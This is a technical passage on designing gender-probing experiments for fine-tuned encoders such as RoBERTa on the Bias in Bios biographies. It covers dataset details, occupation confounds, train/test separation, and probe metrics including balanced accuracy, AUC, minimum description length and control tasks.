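Suppose a layer has two units, each independently equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a biography is about a woman exactly when the units differ. Together, the units contain one bit of information about gender. But the best logistic regression on them assigns every biography a probability of 0.5, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer computes whether the units differ, a logistic regression on that layer is always right. The usable information rises from zero to one bit, while the mutual information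 stays at one bit.

Gender can also take up a larger share of the variance in a layer, which is a separate change. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) measures this as the share of total variance explained by a linear regression that predicts the whole representation from a single feature. In the 300-unit layer imagined earlier, where one very precise unit separates women from men, gender explains about 0.02% of the variance. A difference of 0.2 between women and men in each of a hundred units, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 within a gender, would raise the share to about 8%. The share is an imperfect guide to what the task needs, because it depends partly on how simple a feature is and how early the network learned it.

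Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested how training changes how easily a linear probe can extract a feature from a network. They made images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, trained networks to classify one of the three, and probed for all of them. The feature the task needed became easier to extract than in the untrained network, unless probe accuracy was already at its maximum. The other features became harder to extract, but probe accuracy for them stayed above chance. If résumé scorers behave similarly, training on biased scores should make gender easier to extract, and training on blind scores should make it harder but still possible. The probe results for Peña and colleagues' earlier scorer fit that pattern.

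In experiments on synthetic images, when two features predicted the label equally well, networks favoured the one that was easier to extract before training and sometimes suppressed the other. If text models behave the same way, a scorer that can rely on "she" may represent subtler proxies only weakly, and a new scorer trained on text with such words masked may represent them more strongly.

Gender can also become gradually easier to extract as a language model trains. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) fitted a gender classifier to a BERT-based model's embeddings at each training checkpoint. Accuracy rose steadily to above 92%, with only slight gains after epoch 20. The information was spread over several dimensions, so a search for a single "gender unit" would have missed much of it.

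### Attributes that the objective did not need

A network can also encode an attribute that is almost useless for its task. Song and Shmatikov (2019) call this overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They trained networks on one target, then trained a second classifier to infer a sensitive attribute from the last hidden layer.

| Data | Training target | Attribute inferred | Accuracy | Guessing the commonest class |
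|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Author's age | Which of 151 authors | 38.5% | 6.9% |
| Yelp reviews | Review score | Which of 137 authors | 33.1% | 15.9% |
| Face photographs | Gender | Race | 62.2% | 42.5% |

The attributes had little statistical association with the targets. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), it was 0.13 for the tweets, 0.03 for the reviews and 0.04 for the faces. Race also remained almost as easy to infer when all the faces in the training data showed people of one race, so a network can carry information about an attribute that did not vary in its training data.

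Song and Shmatikov conjecture that complex data lead networks to learn general features, which happen to reveal other attributes. But their comparison with guessing does not show that training was responsible. Hermann and Lampinen could identify both shape and texture more than 60% of the time from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network, compared with 4.3% by chance. Some of what looks like overlearning may be information from the input that training did not remove.

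Song and Shmatikov found stronger evidence for learning in a second experiment, in which they retrained their networks to predict the sensitive attribute from a small amount of new data. When the new data equaled 2% of the original set, the retrained tweet model was 13 percentage points more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same examples. Its original training had evidently produced features that helped identify authors. The networks were convolutional and, unlike BERT and RoBERTa, had no large-scale pre-training on text, so the gain may differ for a résumé scorer.

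## Choosing texts, labels and comparison models

Suppose a probe predicts gender from a model's hidden states with 80% accuracy. The model may have learned to represent gender from its training labels, but pre-training could have produced the same result, and so could the words of the text, even in an untrained model. Or the probe may be detecting occupation, such as nurse or surgeon, rather than gender. Researchers can separate these explanations only if they plan for them when choosing the texts, labels and comparison models.

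### The Bias in Bios biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues built Bias in Bios from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that began with two capitalised words, followed by "is a" or "is an" and an occupation, as in their invented example "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and merged some titles, so that an economics professor counts as a professor. This gave them 397,340 biographies with a median length of 72 tokens. They took the occupation label from the first sentence and the gender label from the pronouns. They then removed the first sentence, so a model has to predict "nurse" from the rest of Nancy Lee's biography.

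The dataset's size varies between papers because researchers have collected the texts again from the web, and some were no longer available. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) used 396,000 biographies, and *Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024) used 393,423. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has a public copy of De-Arteaga and colleagues' dataset. It contains 396,189 texts, 53.9% of them about men, split into 257,478 for training, 39,642 for development and 99,069 for testing.

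The occupations differ greatly in size and gender balance. Professors account for 29.8% of the biographies and rappers for 0.35%. About half of the professors and 90% of the nurses are women, compared with 14.6% of the surgeons in the original test set.

The gender labels seem to be mostly right. *MultiContrievers* (2024) checked 20 random biographies by hand and found no wrong labels, though a sample that small cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 14%. The public copy of De-Arteaga and colleagues' data contains some doubtful rows. One text has no pronouns and is about a teacher called Jim, but is labelled female. Another is labelled "psychologist" but summarises a theory of human needs instead of anyone's life. Because of such rows, even an excellent probe may score slightly below 100%.

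De-Arteaga and colleagues also made a scrubbed version by deleting the subject's first name and eleven words: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". Words such as "husband" and "mother" remain. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov also delete "husband" and "wife" in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022). In *TaCo* (2023), Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues replace every first name with "Sam" and use a dictionary to replace gendered words. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) describes a version that keeps the first sentence and blanks out only the occupation, as in "Alice is a _ working at a hospital". Occupations are easier to predict from that version, but the first sentence also puts the subject's name back into the text. Probe results on "scrubbed" biographies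 are hard to interpret without a list of what the researchers removed.

Jourdan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict gender to measure how well their changes to the texts hide it. The model was right 99% of the time on the original texts and 90% of the time on the altered ones. Because it was trained to predict gender, its accuracy measures how much the texts reveal about gender and doesn't show what a model trained to predict occupation represents.

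### Real occupations and injected bias

An occupation label in Bias in Bios usually states a fact about a person. Nobody lowered it for women, so there is no known penalty for a model to reproduce. Synthetic scores such as those in FairCVdb do contain a penalty, which the researchers added. A researcher who injects a penalty can remove it or double it, and check whether gender becomes easier to extract as the penalty grows. The size of FairCVdb's penalty is unknown, so a study of this kind would need to inject its own, as Isley and colleagues did with master's applications. An injected penalty is less realistic, since real evaluators are unlikely to mark every woman down in the same simple way.

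Researchers can also inject an imbalance without changing any labels. *Balancing out Bias* does this with a second dataset, made up of tweets. Happy tweets in African American English make up 40% of the dataset and sad ones 10%, while happy tweets in Standard American English make up 10% and sad ones 40%. Dialect can therefore be guessed correctly from sentiment alone 80% of the time. A model trained on these tweets can improve its accuracy by using dialect when the sentiment is unclear, even if every label is correct.

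A skewed sample can lead an occupation model to use gender, as a biased label can. The mechanisms differ, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

### The comparison models

To find out whether biased labels made a model represent gender, a researcher needs at least three other models.

| Comparison model | What it means if gender is just as easy to extract from it |
|---|---|
| Randomly initialised encoder | The words of the text are enough, without any learning |
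| Pre-trained encoder | Pre-training is enough, and the task added nothing |
| Model trained on fair labels | The task is enough, and the bias in the labels added nothing |

A randomly initialised encoder has the architecture of BERT or RoBERTa but random weights. It still produces different vectors for different words, so a probe can detect words such as "she". Orgad and colleagues found gender easier to extract from an untrained RoBERTa than from the average RoBERTa fine-tuned on the original biographies. A probe that does better than guessing is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything about gender.

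When a résumé scorer has a frozen encoder, training changes only the new layers, so the comparison has to be between those layers before and after training. The untrained layers replace the random encoder as the comparison model.

The models trained on fair and biased labels should share everything else, including the texts, the number of passes over them and the rule for stopping. Occupation labels have no biased counterpart, so Orgad and colleagues varied the texts instead. Besides the original biographies, they trained models on three altered sets:

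- a scrubbed set
- a subsampled set, with enough biographies removed to leave equal numbers of women and men in each occupation
- an oversampled set, which reaches the same balance by repeating biographies of the rarer gender

Subsampling changes the amount of training data as well as the gender balance. A researcher could separate their effects by training another model on an equally small random sample of the original biographies.

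Every comparison also needs several random seeds. The seed determines the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training texts, and it can affect how easily gender can be extracted much more than it affects task accuracy. Orgad and colleagues trained each version with ten seeds. For the original biographies, occupation accuracy averaged 86.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Gender extractability varied far more, averaging 4.12 with a standard deviation of 1.24. They measured it by compression, which is the length of a plain code for the gender labels divided by the length of the code a probe achieves, so a higher figure means gender is easier to extract.

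If compression varies that much under both training methods, a difference below about 3.4 between one model from each could easily be chance. With ten models from each, the threshold falls to about 1.1.

### A public pair of RoBERTa models

Fine-tuning one RoBERTa took Orgad and colleagues seven hours on a single graphics card, so ready-made models save a lot of time. They released theirs, and the Hugging Face user Fannyjrd has published a smaller set of two occupation models that differ in the gender balance of their training data. Fannyjrd describes *RoBERTa-Bios* as fine-tuned on the original training texts, with names and pronouns intact. Both it and its counterpart, *RoBERTa-Bios-biased*, were trained with three passes over the data, at most 256 tokens per text, and a seed of 42.

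To produce the imbalance, Fannyjrd checked the gender split in each occupation. If one gender made up more than 65% of the biographies, only that gender's biographies stayed in the training set. Otherwise, all the biographies stayed. The second model's training set therefore included only male surgeons and only female nurses.

Based on Eshuijs and colleagues' counts, 16 of the 28 occupations exceed the threshold. Applying the rule to the whole dataset would remove about 15,000 biographies, or 3.8%. The rule changes no labels, so the pair is suitable for studying extreme imbalance but not biased labels.

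The rule also leaves twelve occupations unchanged, including professors, the largest group. As a result, guessing gender from occupation alone would be right about 65% of the time on the altered data, compared with 63% on the original. Any effect on the model's hidden states will probably be concentrated in the sixteen altered occupations, and a single probe score for all 28 could hide it.

The imbalance lowered overall accuracy only slightly. On the original test set, the first model was right 86.9% of the time and the second 85.4%. The main weakness of the pair is that each model has only one seed, so a modest difference between their probe scores could be due to chance. But the rule and the main settings are public, so anyone with a graphics card can train more models with other seeds.

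### When a gender probe reads occupation

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 nurses, of whom 900 are women, and 1,000 surgeons, of whom 100 are women. Suppose also that a model's hidden states encode each person's occupation perfectly and nothing else. A gender probe trained on them will learn to predict "woman" for nurses and "man" for surgeons, and it will be right for 1,800 of the 2,000 people, or 90%. If the test set instead has 100 women and 100 men from each occupation, the same probe will be right for 200 of the 400, or 50%, which is chance.

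The problem is milder in Bias in Bios because the largest occupations are fairly balanced by gender. Guessing gender from occupation alone gives an accuracy of 62.7%, compared with 53.9% for always answering "man". Jourdan and colleagues point out that if a model predicts occupation perfectly, its predictions are therefore enough to guess gender with at least 62.7% accuracy.

The confound matters most when a researcher compares a model before and after fine-tuning on occupations. Fine-tuning should make occupation easier to extract, and this alone could raise a gender probe's accuracy. The researcher might then wrongly report that the model had learned more about gender.

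The most direct remedy is to balance the data by discarding biographies until each occupation has equal numbers of women and men. If guessing gender from occupation is right for a fraction *a* of the people, balancing keeps a fraction 2(1 − *a*) of the texts. That is 20% in the example of nurses and surgeons, and about 75% (74,000 of the 99,069 test texts) in Bias in Bios. In Bias in Bios, balancing discards about four-fifths of the nurses but almost none of the professors.

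The probe's training texts need balancing as well as its test texts. Suppose a writing habit points to the correct gender 70% of the time in both occupations. Among the 1,000 nurses, it points to "man" for 270 women and 70 men. A nurse whose text points to "man" is therefore probably a woman, so a probe trained on the unbalanced data will predict "woman" for every nurse and, by the same logic, "man" for every surgeon. Its accuracy on a balanced test set will be 50%, even though the hidden states contain gender information. A probe trained on balanced texts could reach 70%.

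De-Arteaga and colleagues balanced their data more strictly, taking 1,000 women and 1,000 men from every occupation that had enough of both. That left 21 occupations and 42,000 training texts, or 16% of the original training set. A simple word-based classifier then predicted gender from scrubbed biographies with 65.5% accuracy, and a recurrent neural network did so with 68.2%. The scrubbed texts therefore contain gender information beyond the occupation label. Jourdan and colleagues obtained a much higher accuracy of 90%, but occupation is only one possible reason for the difference. They also used a stronger model, far more training data and a different way of removing gendered words.

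Weighting is an alternative that discards no texts. Eshuijs and colleagues train occupation classifiers with the weight 1/(2P(*g* | *a*)), where P(*g* | *a*) is the share of gender *g* in occupation *a*. The same weights could balance the genders in a probe's training and test scores. If 10% of nurses are men, each man counts 5 times and each woman 0.56 times. The result for nurses then depends heavily on a small number of men, so it is less precise than the total number of texts suggests.

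**Probing within one occupation.** A researcher can instead train and test a probe on surgeons only. The public test set has about 3,400 surgeons, including roughly 500 women, so a gender-balanced set has about 1,000 texts. If half of these are used to train the probe, the margin of error on its accuracy is more than four percentage points either way. This approach is hardly practical for smaller occupations. *medical-bios* is a compromise, with 10,000 biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians, but its standard test set has only 1,000.

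The public test set has about 29,500 texts about professors, but these professors work in many fields. If women are more common in nursing departments than in engineering, a probe can still predict gender from the subject someone teaches. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that differences in specialisation may explain some of what remains after balancing. Neither balancing nor probing within an occupation removes this finer version of the confound.

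The easiest remedy is an occupation-only baseline, which keeps every text and compares the probe with a classifier given only the occupation label. On the unaltered Bias in Bios data, a gender probe would then have to beat 62.7% rather than 50%.

Accuracy can miss real information here too. In the example with the writing habit, the best possible accuracy on the unbalanced data is 90% with or without the habit. But the lowest achievable log loss, which scores a classifier's probabilities, falls from 0.469 bits per person with occupation alone to 0.425 bits with occupation and the habit. A good design is therefore to train one classifier on the occupation label and another on the label together with the hidden state, and compare their log losses. This discards no data, but it requires an occupation label for every text and classifiers with well-calibrated probabilities.

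### Keeping the texts apart

A study of a fine-tuned encoder needs separate texts for training the encoder, training the probe and testing the probe. The encoder may have partly memorised its training texts, so the hidden states it produces for them can differ from those for new texts. A probe trained on those states may fail on new biographies, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that gender is hard to extract. Orgad and colleagues avoid this by taking all their probing texts from the occupation test set. With the public pair, a researcher could balance the 99,069 test texts and divide the remaining 74,000 or so between training the probe, choosing its settings and testing it.

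*Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (2022) reuses five models that Orgad and colleagues released, each trained with a different seed. In the original experiments, the seed also determined which biographies went into the training and test sets. A text from the test set for seed 0 therefore has about a 65% chance of being in the training set for seed 5, so each model needs its own test set.

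Exposure to the biographies during pre-training is harder to control. Part of RoBERTa's pre-training text came from Common Crawl, so that text may have included some of the biographies with their first sentences intact. Models that start from the same pre-trained weights share this exposure, so it should matter less when comparing them with each other than when comparing them with a random encoder.

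Duplicates can also put the same person or wording in both the training and test sets, even after a careful split. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed a biography as a duplicate when its first name, surname and occupation matched another's and the middle names did not conflict. This rule misses a person who appears once as a surgeon and once as a professor, and directory pages that reuse the same sentences for different people. In the public copy, the biographies of a nurse and a psychologist both contain the phrases "diverse experiences" and "affiliates with no hospital". If most people in such a directory are women, a probe can learn to predict "woman" from the directory's wording.

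To prevent this, a researcher can replace names and numbers with placeholders, group texts that share long runs of words, and keep each group on one side of the split. Biographies with the same full name and repeated copies in an oversampled set should also stay together.

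## Extracting hidden states and training the probes

Probing takes little computing because the researcher runs each biography through the encoder once, saves the hidden states and trains a small classifier on them. The RoBERTa settings below come from Orgad and colleagues.

1. Fix the encoder's weights. Switch off dropout too, which zeroes random units during training, so that a text always produces the same vectors. Cut long texts at the same point as in the encoder's training: 128 tokens for Orgad and colleagues' models, 256 for the public pair.
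2. Choose the layers. One pass produces the hidden states of all twelve, so it makes sense to save them all. With one vector per layer, the 74,000 gender-balanced test biographies take up about 2.7 gigabytes.
3. Choose one vector per text, either the first token's hidden state or the average over all tokens. Leave out of the average any padding tokens, which only fill short texts up to a common length.
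4. Standardise the vectors. For each of the 768 numbers, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, using only the probe's training texts to compute both. Otherwise a penalty on large weights discourages the probe from using units with a small range, even if they separate women from men precisely.
5. Train the probe. The usual choice is logistic regression, which computes P(woman) = σ(w·h + b) from a hidden state h and has 769 parameters. Orgad and colleagues trained a linear probe in batches of 16 with a learning rate of 0.001.
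6. Tune on validation texts. This covers the penalty on large weights, the number of passes over the data and, for a study that reports a single layer, the choice of layer.
7. Test once, on texts that played no part in the earlier steps. With 1,000 balanced test texts, a probe that merely guesses has a standard error of 1.6 points. A researcher who tested twelve such probes, one per layer, and reported the best would get about 52.6% on average if their errors were independent.
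8. Repeat with other seeds. New seeds for the probe show only how much the probe varies. A claim about a training method needs several encoders, each fine-tuned with its own seed.

Rerunning a probe on new splits of the same texts does not produce independent evidence. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, ran their probes on pure noise with five random splits and treated the five results as independent. A test that should give false positives 5% of the time gave them 22% to 37% of the time.

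### The layer and the vector

Before the first layer, the first token's vector is the same for every biography, and it gains gender information only as the layers mix in other tokens. An average over all tokens includes the pronouns from the start. If gender appears in the first token's vector only from layer 4, for example, the encoder may have needed that many layers to move the information there from other tokens.

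For a trained classifier, the natural choice is to probe the vector that its output layer receives. This is the first token's vector in Orgad and colleagues' occupation models and the average of the token vectors in Peña and colleagues' résumé scorers. For an encoder without fine-tuning, the average is the safer choice. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) used it in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* because it worked best with pre-trained models.

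Studies disagree about the best layer to probe. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, probed every layer of BERT and RoBERTa on Bias in Bios. Gender tended to become harder to extract up to a layer near the top, then easier, and was easiest to extract from the final layer. Hai and Li probed BERT and GPT-2 on sentences built from templates, most without any demographic cue, and found that the last layer was never the best. Using the best layer instead of the last raised the AUC by 0.9 to 6.0 points, and the best layer was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight cases.

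The texts may explain the difference. In Hai and Li's templates, the only deliberate gender cue is a word such as "man" or "woman", and early layers preserve individual words well. A biography contains many cues, which later layers can combine. Neither study tested this explanation, so it makes sense to probe every layer and report the results for each one.

### Why accuracy misleads

For the surgeons in the public Bias in Bios test set, a probe that always answers "man" is right 85% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the recall for the two genders:

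Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of women classified as women + share of men classified as men)

The probe that always answers "man" scores ½ × (0% + 100%) = 50%.

Balanced accuracy still depends on the cutoff between "man" and "woman". Suppose a probe trained mostly on men gives every female surgeon a 0.30 probability of being a woman and every male surgeon 0.10. With a cutoff of 0.5, it classifies everyone as a man and has a balanced accuracy of 50%, although its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. The AUC, the probability that a random woman gets a higher score than a random man, is 100%. Schröder and colleagues report the area under the precision–recall curve instead. Random guessing on that measure scores the share of positive examples, rather than the 50% it scores on AUC, so their figures are not comparable with AUCs.

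Probe scores can't distinguish between models that all reach the maximum. Schröder and colleagues' linear classifiers scored 1.00 on Bias in Bios with both BERT and RoBERTa. Hai and Li tested six models on gender, race, religion and age, using sentences that all contained an explicit cue, and all 24 AUCs were 1.000. Yet the distance between the two groups' vectors ranged from about 8 to 40 times the spread within a group.

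Accuracy also doesn't measure how difficult the labels were for the probe to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) shows this with ELMo, a 2018 language model. A probe on ELMo's lowest layer predicted words' parts of speech with 93.7% accuracy. When each word in the vocabulary had a random tag instead, accuracy was 96.3%, so accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo represents random tags better than parts of speech.

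Small differences in accuracy can also depend on the seed. With one seed, ELMo's first layer scored 97.48% and its second scored 97.31%. With another, the first layer scored 97.38% and the second scored 97.48%.

### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov instead measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states of some biographies, but only the sender knows the genders. A plain code uses one bit per person. A probe can shorten the message, because a label it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. That is 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5 and 3.3 bits at 0.1, so confident mistakes make the message much longer.

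The receiver needs the same probe to decode the message. In the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and both sides train identical probes on the labels sent so far. They never have to transmit the probe's weights. The total length is:

L_online = t₁·log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states)

K is the number of classes, tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, and pᵢ is the probe trained on those tᵢ labels. The first block uses the plain code because no probe exists yet. The plain code for n labels takes n·log₂K bits, so compression is:

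Compression = n·log₂K / L_online

Suppose two encoders each process the same 1,600 biographies, half of them about women. The costs below are invented.

| Labels in block | Labels used to train the probe | Encoder A, bits per label | Encoder A, bits for block | Encoder B, bits per label | Encoder B, bits for block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.80 | 80 | 0.95 | 95 |
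| 200 | 200 | 0.60 | 120 | 0.85 | 170 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.40 | 160 | 0.60 | 240 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.25 | 200 | 0.25 | 200 |
| Total: 1,600 | | | 660 | | 805 |

The plain code is 1,600 bits long, so compression is 1,600/660 = 2.42 for encoder A and 1,600/805 = 1.99 for encoder B. The two probes end up equally good, but encoder A's compression is higher because its probe gets there with fewer examples.

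This measure gives a sensible result on the ELMo example, where the online code took 173 kilobits for the real parts of speech and 302 for the random tags. When Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, accuracy gave the wrong result in eight of them, while code length gave the right one in all ten. They also tried a variational code, which explicitly includes the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights. It gave similar results, but the online code is easier to use because it doesn't require a Bayesian probe.

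Compression figures are comparable only if the studies used the same number of texts and the same blocks. In the example, even a perfect probe could not exceed a compression of 1,600/100 = 16, because the first 100 labels always take 100 bits. Orgad and colleagues' first block is 2% of the data, which caps compression at 50, and Voita and Titov's is 0.1%, which caps it at 1,000. Using more texts also usually raises compression, because the early blocks, which take more bits per label, become a smaller part of the total.

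Some papers print the ratio inverted. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define compression as the online code divided by the plain code, which would give encoder A a score of 0.41 and make lower values mean that gender was easier to extract. But they interpret higher values as more gender information, so the printed formula is probably a mistake. Readers can check which ratio a study used by looking at a case where gender must be easy to extract, such as biographies with pronouns. If the value is well above 1, the study used the usual ratio.

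A value slightly below 1 is also possible with the usual ratio. It means encoding the labels with the probe's predictions takes more bits than the plain code, typically because the probe assigned high probability to wrong labels.

### Comparing gender with occupation

An accuracy of 80% is mediocre for two genders but impressive for 28 occupations, where random guessing is right 3.6% of the time. Raw bits are no fairer, because there are more bits of occupation to learn. A better comparison is the share of the labels' entropy that the probe removes:

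Share removed = (H − L) / H

H is the entropy of the labels, which is the average log loss when predicting labels from class frequencies alone. L is the probe's average log loss per label on test texts.

With equal numbers of women and men, H is 1 bit for gender. If the probe reduces this to 0.3 bits, it removes 70% of the uncertainty. With 28 equally common occupations, H is log₂28, or 4.81 bits, and a probe that reduces this to 1.2 bits removes 75%. By this measure, occupation would be slightly easier to extract.

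Professors make up 29.8% of the biographies in Bias in Bios, so the entropy of the occupation labels is at most 4.2 bits. With that limit, the same remaining loss of 1.2 bits corresponds to a share of at most 72%, and most of occupation's apparent lead over gender disappears. Using 4.81 bits would count the high frequency of professors as information the probe found in the hidden states. The correction is negligible for gender, since a split of 53.9% to 46.1% has an entropy of 0.996 bits.

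The linear probe for 28 occupations also has about 21,500 parameters, compared with 769 for gender, so a small training set puts it at a greater disadvantage. One remedy is to keep adding training texts until the loss stops falling for both probes.

Some of the gender information may come from occupation. In the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, hidden states that encoded only occupation would remove 53% of the entropy of gender. The balanced texts or the occupation-only baseline described earlier are needed here too.

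### Control tasks and untrained encoders

The random tags in the ELMo example are a control task, an idea from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so the probe can't use grammar and must memorise each word's tag. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. From ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, because its extra capacity had gone almost entirely into memorising words.

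This control needs adapting for gender because, unlike words, most biographies do not recur in the test set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control that assigns random labels to the inputs. When the inputs are whole biographies, a probe cannot apply what it learns from random labels to new texts, so even a powerful probe will score about 50%. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels across whole sequences, and its control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% on a yes-or-no task. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the control, therefore adds nothing to the comparison with guessing.

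Shuffling the gender labels within each occupation is more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly shuffles labels among hidden states at the same position in a model's reasoning, because position alone helps to predict the label. In the biographies, 90% of the nurses would still be labelled as women, but a nurse's label would no longer be linked to the text of that nurse's biography. A control probe could then beat guessing only by recognising occupations, which gives at most 62.7% on the unaltered Bias in Bios data. Any improvement of the real probe over its control comes from other gender information.

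*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures the probe's capacity at all. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a control with random tags. That score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A random tag depends on the word, and hidden states encode which word they came from, so high control accuracy can reflect information in the hidden states as well as the probe's capacity.

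Even an untrained encoder, which has learned nothing about gender, can reveal it. Suppose the encoder gives each word a random vector of length 1 with 768 numbers. Any two such vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a typical dot product of about 0.04. In a 72-token biography that uses "she" three times, the average of the token vectors contains 3/72, or 0.042, of the vector for "she". If the other 69 tokens are all different words, they add noise of only about 0.004 along the vector for "she", so a linear probe that measures this direction will easily detect the pronoun.

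The random layers above distort these vectors but do not erase them, because each layer adds its output to its input. Attention also mixes information from all the tokens into the first token's vector.

Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network and 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising words. Measuring compression also helps distinguish trained from untrained layers. In Voita and Titov's comparison, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained first layer and 95.7% for a random one, but the trained layer's online code was a third shorter.

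For gender, a trained encoder may not score higher than an untrained one, even with a better measure. In Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's scan, gender was easier to extract from untrained encoders than from trained ones at one point near the top of the models. When pronouns are present, a gender probe only needs to recognise words.

### A linear or a nonlinear probe

Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the best-performing probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of how much information the hidden states contain. Hewitt and Liang's results favor simpler probes, since a complex probe may score well by learning the task itself. A strong probe is appropriate for testing whether gender is present in any form, but a linear probe is better for testing whether a linear output layer, like the one in Orgad and colleagues' occupation models, could use it. Peña and colleagues'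 scorers pass the encoder's output through two more layers, so gender information that a linear probe misses in that output could still affect the score.

Linear probes usually do as well as nonlinear ones, or better, on BERT and RoBERTa. Schröder and colleagues compared a linear layer with a one-hidden-layer network on eight datasets, covering identity groups well beyond binary gender. The linear layer had a small but significant advantage for both model families (0.24 standard deviations for BERT and 0.29 for RoBERTa). The two probes tied on Bias in Bios because both reached the maximum score. The nonlinear network did better on Jigsaw, the largest of the datasets used in their transfer tests, which suggests that a nonlinear probe can help when there are enough examples.

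Hai and Li worked with 300 texts at a time and found a clearer advantage for linear probes. Across 72 settings, the median AUC was 1.5 points lower with a one-hidden-layer network than with a linear probe, and 6.8 points lower with a kernel method. The network beat the linear probe by more than half a point in only four settings, but three of those used BERT, so a small network is worth trying as a second probe on BERT. Hewitt and Liang cut their network's hidden layer to 10 units, which raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

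A linear probe is least trustworthy after someone has removed gender with a linear method. In *Is Probing All You Need?*, Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023) applied such a method to BERT vectors of words with a masculine or feminine association, such as "captain" and "lipstick". The accuracy of a linear probe fell from 99.95% to 48.7%. They also measured, without any training, the correlation between a word's original gender association and the share of gender-associated words among its 100 nearest neighbours. It fell only from 0.638 to 0.601. Words with similar associations still clustered together in a pattern that the linear probe could not detect.

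### When a probe misses gender

A probe can fail because the hidden states lack gender information or because the experiment was too weak to find it. Hai and Li derive formulas to distinguish these two cases using the separation between the groups, the share of texts with any gender cue, the curvature of the space where the vectors lie, and the sample size.

**Separation.** Let Δ be the difference between the average vectors for women and men, and Σ the covariance within each group. The separation s is the distance between the averages in units of the spread within a group:

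s² = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ

If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance and their separation is s, the best possible AUC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A separation of 1 gives 76% and a separation of 4 gives 99.8%. The AUC could not distinguish separations of 8 and 40 because both give almost 100%. With 768 dimensions, 300 texts and no real difference between the groups, the simplest estimate of s was 3.24, although the true value was 0. Estimating Δ separately on two halves of the data reduced the estimate to 0.50.

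**The share of texts with a cue.** Suppose only a share α of the texts contain any gender cue, and the others lie midway between the two groups. The best possible AUC becomes:

AUC_max = α²·Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)·Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

The terms cover woman–man pairs in which both texts have a cue, only one does, or neither does. When the cues are unmistakable, a probe ranks a pair correctly if either text has one and is right half the time otherwise. With cues in 30% of the texts, 49% of the pairs have none, so the maximum is 51% + 24.5% = 75.5%. A nonlinear probe cannot exceed this limit, because the texts don't contain the missing information.

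Hai and Li tested the formula on template sentences. For gender in BERT, s was 13.27 and the AUC was 1.000 when every sentence had a cue. With 300 sentences and cues in 30% of them, the AUC fell to 0.671, although the model was the same. The theoretical maximum was 0.755. The shortfall probably reflects the small training set, since BERT's probes were further below the theoretical maximum than those of the other five models.

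In the original Bias in Bios texts, nearly every biography has a pronoun, so α is close to 1. After scrubbing, α is unknown, and we cannot determine both α and s from one AUC. An AUC of 0.755 could mean that 30% of the biographies still contain an obvious cue such as "mother", or that all of them contain faint cues with a separation of about 1. Counting the remaining gendered words would help distinguish these cases.

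**Curvature.** A linear probe measures straight-line distances. If the vectors lie on a sphere of curvature κ, its radius is 1/√κ, and two groups can never be further apart in a straight line than the diameter, 2/√κ. With a spread of σ_w along that line, the AUC has a ceiling:

AUC ≤ Φ(√2 / (√κ·σ_w))

On a sphere of radius 1 with a spread of 1, the highest possible score is 92%. Two groups 3 units apart along the surface would score about 98% if the surface were flat.

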